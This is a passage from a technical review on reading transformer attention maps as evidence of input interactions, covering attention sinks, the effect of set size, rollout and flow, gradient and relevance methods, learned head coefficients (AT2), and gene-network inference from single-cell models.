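Attention sinks receive large weights but carry little content, so they can dominate an averaged attention map without showing much about which inputs depend on each other. In BERT, a head often puts more than half of its attention on separator tokens, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026).

Much of the recent work on sinks concerns causal language models, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every token can attend to the first one, and that attention never updates the first token's representation. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) found that sinks form under causal masks even without position codes. They formed on the first token under an ordinary causal mask, but on all of the first K tokens when the mask treated them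 as a shared prefix.

Position codes can also contribute to the sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found that only the first position's key points in much the same direction as a constant that the model adds to every query. In *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026), the sink moved away from the first token when the researchers inserted a fixed token in second place during training, but not when they inserted it about 16 places in.

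These results mostly concern where a sink forms. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) gives the clearest argument for why a network would need one. The task is to output the average of the preceding tokens at a special trigger token and zero everywhere else. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head can't give every token zero weight. If it leaves noticeable weight on ordinary tokens when it should output zero, their value vectors must be close to zero. But a token's value vector is the same whichever token attends to it, so the head would then have only near-zero vectors to average at the trigger. The head can avoid this by putting nearly all its weight on a token with no content when it should output zero.

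Ran-Milo proves that a single accurate layer must do this at every non-trigger position, and that a deeper network must do it in at least one layer at some position. The proof also suggests replacing the softmax with a function whose weights needn't sum to one. This solves the task without a sink, and trained networks behaved accordingly.

The survey describes other accounts, in which sinks act as a constant bias term or accompany a few extremely large activations. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* suggests that sinks may also help by slowing the tendency of repeated attention to make all tokens alike. These accounts are compatible, and a head with nothing to add could well use whichever token the mask and position codes make convenient as a sink.

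*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that a layer's output can't take position into account without a causal mask or position codes. Any sink in a set network that lacks both therefore has to depend on content. The nearest well-studied cases are BERT, where sinks tend to form on separators, and image transformers, where they tend to form on background patches with small value vectors. Neither model has a causal mask, but both have position codes, so they only show that a sink doesn't need to be at the start.

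Ran-Milo's theorem assumes a first token and a causal mask, so it doesn't cover sets, but the argument about value vectors has little to do with order. The head that Sanford and colleagues built to find matching pairs has no causal mask, and it also relies on a blank element to absorb the weight of elements without a match. I therefore expect sinks in some set networks, perhaps on a class token or a very common, uninformative kind of cell.

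Sinks make averaging over inputs especially risky, because a head may send most of its attention to a sink on most inputs and be active only on the rest. Ran-Milo cites a head in Llama 2 that is active on computer code but, on Wikipedia text, sends its attention to the first token. A similar head in a set network might give a pair a weight of 0.8 on 5% of inputs, and give the pair 0.01 and a sink 0.9 on the other 95%. The average weight would be about 0.05 for the pair and 0.86 for the sink. Deleting the sink and rescaling the other weights on each input doesn't solve this, because the small remaining weights of an inactive head would then look as strong as the weights of an active one.

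### Weights shrink as sets grow

Adding an element to a set can only lower the softmax weights of the elements already there, as long as their scores stay the same. Suppose that one element has a score of 3 and all the others have a score of 0:

| Elements in the set | Weight on the high-scoring element | Weight relative to an equal share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 16.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 19.7 |
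| 10,000 | 0.0020 | 20.0 |

A fixed threshold, such as 0.1, would count this as a strong connection in the two smaller sets but miss it in the two larger ones. Dividing the weight by an equal share (1/n) helps, but the result still depends on set size when sets are small. The ratio between two weights in the same row of one head is safer. Here it is always about 20, because it depends only on the difference between the two scores.

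When researchers average attention over sets of different sizes, the small sets dominate. If a pair occurs in one set of 10 elements and nine sets of 1,000, with the scores above, the small set supplies about 80% of the pair's total attention weight.

The lower weight in a large set is partly accurate, since one element among thousands usually contributes less to the average. But many small weights can add up. If 500 of 1,000 elements have a score of 3 and the rest have a score of 0, each of the 500 has a weight of only 0.0019, but together they have 95% of the total. A threshold applied to each pair separately would discard all of them.

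### From i to j and from j to i

The attention weight from one element to another usually differs from the weight in the opposite direction, and many interaction maps combine the two. In a set with one rare cell and 99 common ones, if the rare cell attends equally to all the others, it gives each a weight of about 0.01, while each common cell might give the rare one 0.5. The average is about 0.26, the same as for a pair with weights of 0.26 in both directions.

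Whether losing direction matters depends on the claim. The four-term interaction is symmetric, so it has only one value for each pair. Transfer and dependence have a direction, as do many biological relationships. Rao and colleagues could reasonably make their maps symmetric because contact between two amino acids is mutual. A symmetric map of gene regulation, however, would not show which gene regulates the other.

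### Inducing points leave nothing to average

When the Set Transformer uses inducing points (learned vectors that relay content between elements), it has no element-by-element attention matrix to average.

One could build a substitute by multiplying the two tables that connect elements with inducing points. Its entry for i and j would add up all the routes from j to i through the inducing points. But each inducing point passes through a feed-forward network on the way, so the product doesn't describe exactly what reaches i. With m inducing points, the product also has a rank of at most m, which limits the patterns it can contain. If there were only one inducing point, every row would be identical.

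The product therefore shows groups better than pairs. In Lee and colleagues' example of clustering points on a plane, the inducing points might spread out like a grid, letting the network compare elements by their closeness to the grid. Two elements that use the same inducing point may have something in common, but we would need to test the network's outputs to find out whether it uses them together.

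### What an average over proteins hides

*TransformerGO* (Ieremie, Ewing and Niranjan, 2022) provides a good example of averaging in a real set network. Its model predicts whether two proteins interact from the terms that biologists have given each protein in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary. These terms describe where a protein is found in the cell, what it does at the molecular level and which biological processes it takes part in. The encoder receives one protein's terms and the decoder receives the other's, without position codes or a causal mask.

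To find out which terms mattered to each other, they averaged attention over all three layers and eight heads, and then over the dataset X:

Mᵢⱼ = Σ f(A, B) αᵢⱼ(A, B) / Σ f(A, B), with both sums running over all protein pairs (A, B) in X

Here αᵢⱼ(A, B) is the attention from term i to term j for proteins A and B, and f is 1 if both terms occur in that input and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the number of inputs that contain the pair keeps common pairs from getting larger entries just for being common.

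Averaging hides how much a pair's attention weight varies between inputs and how often the pair occurs. An entry of 0.1 could mean a weight of 0.1 in every input, or a weight of 1 in a tenth of them and 0 in the rest. The second case would suggest that the link depends on the other terms present. A pair that occurs once also counts as much as one that occurs 10,000 times, although its average is far less reliable.

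Set size is also a problem, because proteins with few terms tend to produce larger weights. Their interactions seem to be the hardest to predict. When Ieremie and colleagues trained and tested the model only on human protein pairs with up to six terms in total, its AUROC was 0.711, compared with 0.951 for pairs with more than 30. The average may therefore be influenced most by the inputs with the least information about how the proteins interact.

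They then summed each column of M to get a total for each term. For terms about location and molecular function, this total closely followed how common the term was, and they suggest that the model treats frequent terms as good indicators of interaction. But summing a column brings back the frequency that the formula had removed, so a network that ignored the terms' meaning would show the same pattern. If every input had 20 terms and every weight were 0.05, a term that occurs alongside 2,000 different terms would total 100, and one that occurs alongside 40 would total 2.

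Terms for biological processes received little total attention even though they were common, which this arithmetic doesn't explain. They were also the most informative terms when used alone. Trained on one type of term at a time, the model had an AUROC of 0.948 on human proteins with process terms, 0.924 with location terms and 0.900 with function terms, against 0.958 with all three. These results make it hard to accept Ieremie and colleagues' view that the low totals are evidence that the model ignores noise.

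At least two explanations could reconcile these findings. The full model may rely on location terms that carry much of the same information as the process terms, or the process terms may have low weights but large value vectors. Removing the process terms from the full model's input would help decide between these explanations.

Ieremie and colleagues' heat maps of attention between the two proteins also contain vertical stripes, where many terms attend to the same one, such as "cytosol" (the fluid inside a cell). They interpret the stripes as marking important terms. But vertical stripes in BERT are typical of attention sinks, and a very general term like "cytosol" would be a natural place for one. The averaged weights can't distinguish an important term from a sink, though the lengths of the value vectors would help.

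### A case where averaging worked fairly well

Averaging can still give a useful ranking of single elements. *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data* (Gorishniy et al., 2021) introduced the FT-Transformer, which treats each column of a data table as an element and makes its prediction from an added class token. The paper takes only the class token's row of attention weights and averages it over heads, layers and all the training examples. This gives one weight per column and none for pairs of columns.

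They compared the result with permutation importance, which measures how much worse the predictions get when the values in one column are shuffled between examples. The table shows the rank correlations, along with those for integrated gradients, which take much longer to compute.

| Dataset | Averaged attention | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Helena | 0.77 | 0.74 |
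| Jannis | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Higgs | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| ALOI | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Year | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Covertype | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Microsoft | 0.86 | 0.56 |

Attention had the higher correlation on five of the eight datasets, and its correlation never fell below 0.77. Many of the usual problems are milder here. Every example has the same columns, so set size doesn't vary and each column keeps the same meaning. The class token's row also leads directly to the prediction. Finally, the goal was an overall ranking of columns, which can be accurate despite errors that would ruin an explanation of a single prediction.

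The same approach did much worse at identifying which pairs of inputs depend on each other. In *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning*, Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) generated ten-column tables from known networks of dependencies and trained several models, including the FT-Transformer, to predict one column from the other nine. They averaged the FT-Transformer's whole attention matrix over examples, heads and layers. The AUROC for finding the true connections stayed at about 0.5, which is chance level, with up to 100,000 training examples. A statistical method designed to find such connections came very close to 1 on the simpler, Gaussian data.

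The test used by Dubbeldam and colleagues can't really support their conclusion that attention doesn't capture feature interactions. It counts two columns as connected if they are still related once all the other columns are known. That is a property of the data, whereas the model only had to predict one column. For Gaussian data, the best prediction is a weighted sum of the columns directly connected to the target, so links among the other nine columns, which make up 36 of the 45 possible pairs, don't help. An attention map that perfectly reflected how an ideal model works could therefore still score poorly.

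They also found that most of the models predicted better, especially with little data, when they could attend only along true connections. But this restriction also identifies the columns directly connected to the target, and that alone could account for the gain, so the result doesn't establish that the models needed the whole network of dependencies. The one model that didn't clearly benefit has no separate element for the target, which fits this explanation.

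Dubbeldam and colleagues' adjustment for the softmax may have made matters worse. They set each column's attention to itself to zero, then divided the other weights in its row by the largest of them. If a column's weight on itself is 0.99 and its largest weight on any other column is 0.002, that 0.002 becomes 1, the strongest possible connection. They acknowledge that averaging over heads and layers might obscure some signals, but say they found no strong evidence that combining them differently would change the conclusion.

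In the FT-Transformer's own software, the last block computes only the class token's row, according to *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026). The columns therefore attend to each other in only two of the default network's three blocks.

### What to ask of an averaged map

Anyone who presents an averaged attention map as a map of interactions should be able to supply a few further results:

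- **Spread.** For each highlighted pair, how many inputs contained it, and how much did its weight vary between inputs, heads and layers?
- **A baseline.** What does the map look like if every weight is replaced with an equal share, using the same inputs? Any pattern that remains comes from the frequency of the elements and the sizes of the sets. A network trained on shuffled labels is a useful second baseline.
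- **Value vectors.** Do the columns with high weights in every row also have value vectors of normal length? If not, they are probably sinks.
- **Direction.** What were the two weights for each pair before anyone combined them?
- **Retraining.** Do the same pairs stand out when the network is trained again from a different random start?
- **Removal.** Do highlighted pairs have larger measured interactions than pairs with low weights that are about equally common?

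The last check is the most informative and needn't take much computation. Testing 100 highlighted pairs and 100 comparison pairs, each in 50 inputs, would take 40,000 runs at four runs per pair and input. For a network as small as TransformerGO, that is much less than training it takes.

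## Better ways to combine heads and layers

A plain average of attention matrices leaves out the order of the layers, the content that each weight multiplies and how much each head affects the output. Researchers have proposed fixes for all of these problems. The simplest only multiply the attention matrices in the right order, while others use value vectors or gradients. A more recent method removes parts of the input and uses the results to learn how much to rely on each head.

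### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced two methods that need only the attention weights. The first is attention rollout, which the tissue-slide benchmark used for its transformers. If W is a layer's average over heads and I is the identity matrix, which represents the skip connection, each layer gets the matrix

A = ½W + ½I

Rollout multiplies these matrices, with the last layer on the left:

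R = A_L ⋯ A₂ A₁

The entry Rᵢⱼ sums the weights of all routes from input j to the final representation of i, where each route's weight is the product of the weights along it.

In the two-layer example from the preceding section, j copies k in layer 1 and i copies j in layer 2. The plain average gave i a weight of 0.5 on itself, 0.5 on j and 0 on k. With rollout, half of i's final description comes from its earlier one, through the skip connections. The other half comes from position j, which by then holds equal parts of j and k. Rollout gives i a weight of 0.5 on itself and 0.25 each on j and k. If we swap the layers, the weights become 0.5 on i, 0.5 on j and 0 on k. Both rollout results are right if the heads copy content unchanged and the skip connection carries exactly half of it.

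Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and finds the most that could pass between the final i and each input. In the example, the pipe between i and position j has a capacity of 0.5, as do the two pipes from position j to inputs j and k. Either j or k could therefore fill the first pipe, but not both at once. The method calculates the flow for each input separately, so i, j and k all score 0.5. Each score is best understood as an upper limit on what that input could have contributed under the same assumptions about copying.

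Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that reads the start of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predicts whether the verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, measured the effect on the prediction, and correlated these effects with the class token's attention scores across 2,000 sentences.

| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
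|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, both methods are much better than raw attention. But the raw weights of the first layer, which still connect actual words, do almost as well as either. The comparison also depends heavily on the class token. In layer 1, rollout halves all the class token's weights and adds 0.5 to its weight on itself, so the order of the other words can't change. The drop from 0.69 to 0.32 must therefore come entirely from the class token's place in the ranking.

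On a second task, judging sentiment with DistilBERT, the correlation with gradients in the last layer was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, all too low to be useful.

Flow also takes far more computation than rollout. By Abnar and Zuidema's estimates, doubling the number of elements multiplies the computation by four for rollout and by 16 for flow. *AtMan* (2023) describes flow as requiring too much computation for large language models. It tested rollout, which scored 23.1 for precision on a question-answering task, compared with 73.7 for its own perturbation method. However, Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout for networks without a causal mask, and *AtMan* applied it to models that have one.

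### Rollout in deep networks

Rollout has another problem for studying pairs, because the rows of R become more alike with every layer. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) measured this in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, using transformers that predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements. These transformers treat each measurement as an element and use no position codes, so their design is close to that of a set network, except that each element has a fixed identity.

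Their measure, the Dobrushin coefficient, is half the largest total difference between any two rows. It is 0 when all the rows are identical and 1 when at least two rows have no overlap. They computed it for the rollout matrix averaged over the test set. The last column below gives the value we would expect if, within each layer, every element had the same row of attention weights. Only the skip connections would then make the rows differ, and each layer would halve those differences.

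| Layers | Measured coefficient | (½)^L |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

The two columns are close, so rollout's assumption that the skip connection carries half of the content seems to determine how fast the rows converge. If that share were 90% instead, the coefficient would still be 0.12 after 20 layers, even with identical attention rows. The real networks predicted age about equally well at every depth, so there is no sign that the deeper ones had lost anything comparable.

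With 11 or more layers, rollout is in effect one list of scores repeated 72 times. Biccari and colleagues compared this list with approximate Shapley values computed from gradients. On average, the two lists shared between half and three-quarters of their top six measurements, but the correlation between their complete rankings was close to zero. They present rollout as a description of how attention spreads through the layers, and explicitly not as a faithful explanation of the prediction.

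### Whether flows are Shapley values

*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to prefer flow. In game theory, when several players earn a payoff together, a player's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the payoff over all the orders in which the players could join. The Shapley values sum to the full payoff, and a player that never adds anything gets zero.

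Ethayarajh and Jurafsky first prove that raw attention weights can't be Shapley values if some elements receive more attention than others. The payoff would have to be the total attention within the group. Since each row of weights sums to 1 whichever elements are present, every element that attends to others adds 1 to any group it joins. All these elements would then have the same Shapley value, however much attention they received. They say the proof extends to rollout.

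In the Shapley value analysis of attention flow, the players all come from a single layer, and a group's payoff is the total flow through its members. The flow algorithm runs only once, on the whole network, so removing a player removes its own flow and leaves the others' unchanged. The flow through each player is therefore its Shapley value.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proof that attention flows are Shapley values is correct, but we learn very little about flow from it because the same argument works for any list of scores. If a group's payoff is the sum of its members' fixed scores, each member's Shapley value is its score. This is also true of raw attention weights if they stay fixed when a member leaves. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky let the weights readjust in their proof that raw weights are not Shapley values, but hold the flow fixed in their proof about flow.

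The theorem also doesn't cover the scores that Abnar and Zuidema calculated. In the two-layer example, those scores add up to 1.5, but at most 1 in total can reach i from all the inputs. A single flow to i would assign 0.5 to i and split the other 0.5 between j and k in any proportion, so the scores for j and k would depend on which split the algorithm happened to choose. And in a game where payoffs simply add up, no two players interact. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that their payoff doesn't reflect whether the prediction is correct. The payoff isn't the network's output, so the guarantees of Shapley values don't apply here to what the network's prediction depends on.

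### Adding the value vectors

Rollout and flow can't detect an attention sink, because they ignore what each element passes on. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* measures the length of each element's whole contribution through a head:

‖aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ‖

In BERT, the length of the vector W_O W_V xⱼ typically varied by about 22% around its average, so accounting for it changes the results only moderately for most words. Separator tokens are the important exception, because their attention weights tended to be large when their vectors were short. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for these tokens, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words.

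BERT also seems to use vector length to reduce the influence of common words. Rarer words had longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but rarity had almost no correlation with the attention weights (0.06). In the protein network in the preceding section, the total attention on a term closely followed how common the term was. If that network also shortens the vectors of common terms, its attention weights would greatly exaggerate those terms' contribution.

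To combine heads, it is better to add their contributions before measuring the length:

‖Σ_h aᵢⱼ⁽ʰ⁾ W_O⁽ʰ⁾ W_V⁽ʰ⁾ xⱼ‖

Two heads whose outputs point in opposite directions then cancel out, as they do in the network. The result still describes only one layer, and a long vector may point in a direction that later layers don't use.

Value zeroing replaces j's value vectors in a layer with zeros, keeps all the attention weights and measures how much the layer's output for i changes. Unlike the vector length, this measure accounts for the feed-forward network and any rescaling. Unlike cutting a connection, it doesn't redistribute weight to other elements, so a sink whose value is already zero gets a score of zero. Value zeroing is therefore a good test of whether i received content from j, but it doesn't show the effect j has by drawing weight away from other elements.

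### Weighting by gradients

None of these scores depends on which output we want to explain, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out for rollout. Chefer and colleagues addressed this in 2021 by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, which is the slope of the chosen output with respect to that weight. Nguyen, Lee and Kim (2023), in *Inspecting Explainability of Transformer Models with Additional Statistical Information*, give the simpler version of the rule:

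Ā = average over heads of (A × gradient)⁺

R ← R + ĀR

The multiplication is entry by entry, the plus sign means that negative products are set to zero, and R starts as the identity matrix. Since R + ĀR equals (I + Ā)R, this is the same as rollout, except that each head is weighted by its effect on the chosen output and the rows need not sum to one.

Because the rule discards negative products, it credits j with a positive contribution from one head even when another head cancels it out. For the same reason, the finished map can't show evidence against a class.

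Nguyen and colleagues report that Chefer and colleagues' method outperformed rollout for image transformers, both at outlining objects and in tests that remove patches. But it failed on a different design, the Swin Transformer, where it highlighted only patches in the corners of the image. Nguyen and colleagues traced the problem to the rescaling step, which the method ignores, and divided each patch's scores by the patch's standard deviation. On an ordinary image transformer, this made the map look better to people, raising the share of pixels it correctly assigned to object or background from 76.3% to 80.0%. The map was not much more faithful, since the results of the removal tests improved by less than one percentage point.

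### Rules for tracing relevance backwards

Relevance propagation, one of the two best methods in the tissue-slide benchmark, traces the output back to the inputs layer by layer. For attention, the main decision is how to treat the weights. Take one entry of a head's mixture, oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, and suppose that later layers have assigned it a relevance of r. One rule treats the weights as constants and gives each value

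r · aᵢⱼvⱼ / oᵢ

A newer rule splits the credit equally between the value and the attention weight, then traces the attention weight's half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. This seems more complete, because the network also computes its attention weights from the input.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports two faults in the newer rule. First, splitting the credit for a product equally between its two factors makes the result depend on how the numbers are grouped. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, multiplying the first two numbers first gives them 6 each and the 4 gets 12. Multiplying the last two first gives them 6 each and the 2 gets 12. But replacing any of the three numbers with zero would remove the whole 24.

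Second, the softmax step uses a linear approximation, which may be inaccurate for a change as large as removing a word. You et al. compared both rules with leave-one-out scores for BERT on film reviews. They also ran the two-curve removal test, in which a larger gap between the curves is better.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, sentences | Correlation with leave-one-out, full reviews | Gap, sentences | Gap, full reviews |
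|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Relevance, split with the weights | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Relevance, weights held constant | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Treating the weights as constants brought the scores much closer to leave-one-out on single sentences, mostly because of changes in the middle and later layers. It made almost no difference on full reviews, and You et al. suggest this is because words in longer texts overlap more in what they contribute.

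The last row of the table is a reason to question leave-one-out as the standard. On full reviews, both relevance rules are much better than leave-one-out at predicting what happens when many words are removed. A long review may contain ten words of praise, and removing any one of them changes little. Tissue slides and cell samples have even more redundancy, so agreement with leave-one-out is probably a poor target for large sets.

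### Games built from attention weights

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, tried a different connection with Shapley values. Computing real Shapley values requires many runs of the network, so they replaced the network's output with a payoff that they could calculate from a single table. Each entry Mᵢⱼ is the attention weight times its gradient, with negative gradients set to zero, averaged over all heads and layers. They proposed three games:

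- A group's payoff is the sum of the class token's entries for its members.
- It is the sum of Mᵢⱼ + Mⱼᵢ over all pairs within the group.
- It is the sum over pairs of whichever is larger, Mᵢⱼ or Mⱼᵢ.

They masked the highest-scoring words and measured how much BERT's output fell, averaging over several numbers of masked words. SHAP is a standard method that estimates Shapley values by masking words and running the real network.

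| Score | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| First game, attention weights only | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Second game, attention weights only | 0.098 | 0.106 | 0.051 |
| First game, with gradients | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| Second game, with gradients | 0.166 | 0.125 | 0.102 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Gradients helped in every case, and the first game with gradients was about as good as SHAP. But as Eggen and colleagues note, this game's payoff is a plain sum, so the Shapley calculation just returns the class token's entries. The good result is therefore evidence for gradient weighting, but not for using game theory.

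In the second game, the Shapley value gives each element half the value of every pair it belongs to, apart from a correction for groups of one. The same formula makes the exact answer easy to compute for the third game, because the larger of two fixed numbers is also fixed for each pair. Eggen and colleagues mistakenly say that no such shortcut exists because taking a maximum is nonlinear, and they instead estimated the third game from 100 sampled groups per text. On full film reviews, one way of sampling scored only 0.059 even with gradients, compared with 0.039 for random scores.

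Eggen and colleagues also compared attention weights with measured interactions, which seems not to have been done elsewhere. In a few selected sentences, raw attention weights correlated weakly and inconsistently with Shapley interaction values. The gradients with respect to those weights correlated more strongly, and in more layers and heads. They call this analysis preliminary and give no figures, so it is only tentative evidence, but it agrees with the rest of the evidence on gradients.

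### Learning how far to trust each head

All the methods so far use a fixed formula. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead treat each head's attention weight as a clue whose usefulness they can measure. Their method, AT2, explains which parts of a text led a language model to write a particular sentence. The score of a part s is

score(s) = Σ θ_h A_h(s), with the sum running over all heads in all layers

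A_h(s) is the attention that head h gives to s, summed over the tokens in s and averaged over the tokens of the generated sentence. The coefficient θ_h is the same for every input and may be negative. If every θ_h were equal, the score would be the plain average.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and ran 32 removal experiments on each. In each experiment, they removed each token with a probability of one half, by blocking all attention to it, and recorded the probability that the model would still write the same sentence. They then adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining tokens and these probabilities, expressed as log-odds. This takes 64,000 runs of the model but is done only once, and explaining a new sentence requires no removals.

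The evaluation used two measures of quality on examples outside the training data. The top-five drop is the fall in the log-probability of the sentence when the five highest-scoring parts are removed. It tests whether the method finds the most important parts. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is computed by removing random groups of parts and taking the rank correlation between the summed scores of the remaining parts and the actual probability of the sentence. It also tests whether the method ranks the effects of arbitrary groups correctly.

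The experiments covered two kinds of task, with 400 test examples from each dataset:

- Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini answered questions or wrote summaries based on a supplied text. The four datasets were CNN DailyMail, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO.
- DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, worked on questions from DROP and Global Opinions QA. Here AT2 scored parts of the reasoning as well as any supplied text.

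AT2 consistently beat both plain averaging and a gradient-based score. It performed about as well as fitting a separate model to each example using many removals, which was the most direct method compared and needed the most computation. The gain over averaging was especially clear for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging did quite badly. Once the attention weights were saved or recomputed, AT2 took less than half the time of one run of the model, while the per-example method needed at least 32 runs for similar quality. Including training, AT2 requires less total computation than the per-example method after about 2,000 explanations.

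Coefficients trained on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself, and coefficients learned from single tokens also worked for whole sentences. The most influential heads were mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread throughout the other two models, so a rule of thumb such as "read the last layer" would not have worked for all three.

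As a practical test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the scores to discard less important passages before the model answered questions from HotpotQA. This improved the answers more than choosing the passages by average attention or by 32 removals per example did.

### The same method for images

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, extended this approach to models that reason about images. They divide an image into regions of similar patches, usually 16 to 128 of them, and learn one coefficient per head from 2,000 examples with 32 removals each. The scores can then appear while the model is still writing. They tested four models on mathematics, science, documents, code and general questions. These are the averages for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking:

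| Method | LDS | Top-five drop | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Input gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Activation maps | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| Learned coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Random scores have an LDS of 0.31 instead of zero, probably because any set of positive scores predicts a larger effect when more regions are missing. Plain averaging, at 0.40, is therefore only a little better than random scores. With learned coefficients, the same attention weights perform as well as the best methods and need about a hundredth of the computation. The other three models gave almost the same results, with an LDS of 0.40 or 0.41 for averaging and 0.70 for learned coefficients.

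The coefficients transferred less well here than in AT2. Their LDS was 0.70 to 0.74 on the kind of task they were trained on, but 0.53 to 0.65 on other kinds. Training on a mixture of tasks removed the problem. About 1,000 examples were enough to reach 90% of the best performance.

Kang and colleagues also report that the predicted effects become less accurate early in chains of reasoning that end in a wrong answer, and suggest using this as a warning sign. However, they trained the coefficients only on examples that the model had answered correctly, so the decline might be partly due to unfamiliar cases. A calibration meant to help explain a network's errors should include examples that the network got wrong.

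Both studies show that attention weights contain a lot of information about which parts of the input matter, even in models where the plain average is nearly useless. But the weights don't show which heads to rely on. Rao and colleagues used known contacts to solve this problem in protein models. AT2 uses removal experiments instead, so it indicates what the model depends on rather than what is true about proteins.

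### From elements to pairs

The methods differ in what they score and in what they need besides the attention weights:

| Method | What gets a score | What it needs besides the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout and flow | An input and a final position | Nothing |
| Weight × vector length | A pair within one layer | Value vectors and output matrices |
| Value zeroing | A pair within one layer | Rerunning the layer |
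| Gradient-weighted maps | A pair, usually reduced to one score per element | Gradients for a chosen output |
| Relevance propagation | An element | A backward pass for a chosen output |
| Games built from attention | An element | Gradients for a chosen output |
| AT2 and its extension | An element or a group | Removal experiments for each model |

None of the pair scores measures interaction, since they only track how much content or influence passes from one element to another. AT2 also leaves out interactions, because it predicts the effect of removing a group by adding its members' scores.

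The tissue-slide benchmark tested rollout and relevance propagation thoroughly on sets, and relevance propagation did far better. The evidence for the other methods comes from text and images. AT2 should be easy to adapt to sets, but its removal experiments would need to change. In a bag with 75 cells of each of two cooperating kinds and 100 irrelevant cells, removing each cell with a probability of one half would practically never eliminate either cooperating kind. The output would therefore stay the same, leaving no signal for fitting the coefficients. If each experiment kept only 2% of the 250 cells, at least one cell of each cooperating kind would remain about 60% of the time, but the network would have to produce sensible outputs for bags of about five cells.

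The same idea could work for interactions. One could measure the four-term difference for a sample of pairs and learn which heads' weights, aᵢⱼ + aⱼᵢ, predict it. With 2,000 sets and 32 pairs from each, this would take about 194,000 runs of the network, three times as many as AT2's training. This is feasible for a small network that processes sets, and would directly test whether an attention matrix contains information about interactions that a plain average hides.

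## Attention maps as evidence about genes and particles

Biologists and physicists who interpret a network's attention weights have mostly read them directly or averaged them, without first measuring how reliable each head is. Biologists usually hope that a large weight between two genes means that they affect each other in living cells, while physicists have mostly asked whether a network that classifies jets has learned the physics they already know.

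### From a cell to a gene network

In models of single cells, the set is one cell and the elements are its genes. *Mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models* describes the two best-known designs, scGPT and Geneformer. scGPT pairs each gene with its expression level, hides some of the levels and learns to predict them from the rest. Geneformer sorts a cell's genes from highest to lowest expression and learns to fill in hidden genes. This order only encodes the expression levels, so the input still describes a set.

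To turn attention into a gene network, a researcher averages the attention weight for each ordered pair of genes over many cells and keeps the pairs with the largest averages as candidate links. Ideally, the links from a transcription factor (a protein that turns other genes up or down) lead to the genes it controls. Geneformer's developers encourage this approach in their documentation, writing that the model encodes "network hierarchy in the attention weights". *Identifying Biological Priors and Structure in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2024) used attention rollout to look for biological structure in Geneformer's attention maps.

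### Silencing one gene at a time

If a large weight between genes A and B means that A regulates B, silencing A should change the activity of B. Kendiukhov's *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tests this with published experiments in which biologists silenced about 2,000 genes, one at a time, in K562 leukaemia cells. For each of 280 silenced genes, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by Geneformer's attention weights and computed the AUROC for finding the ones whose activity changed. Kendiukhov took the weights from layer 13 of Geneformer's 18 layers, a choice made beforehand using brain tissue.

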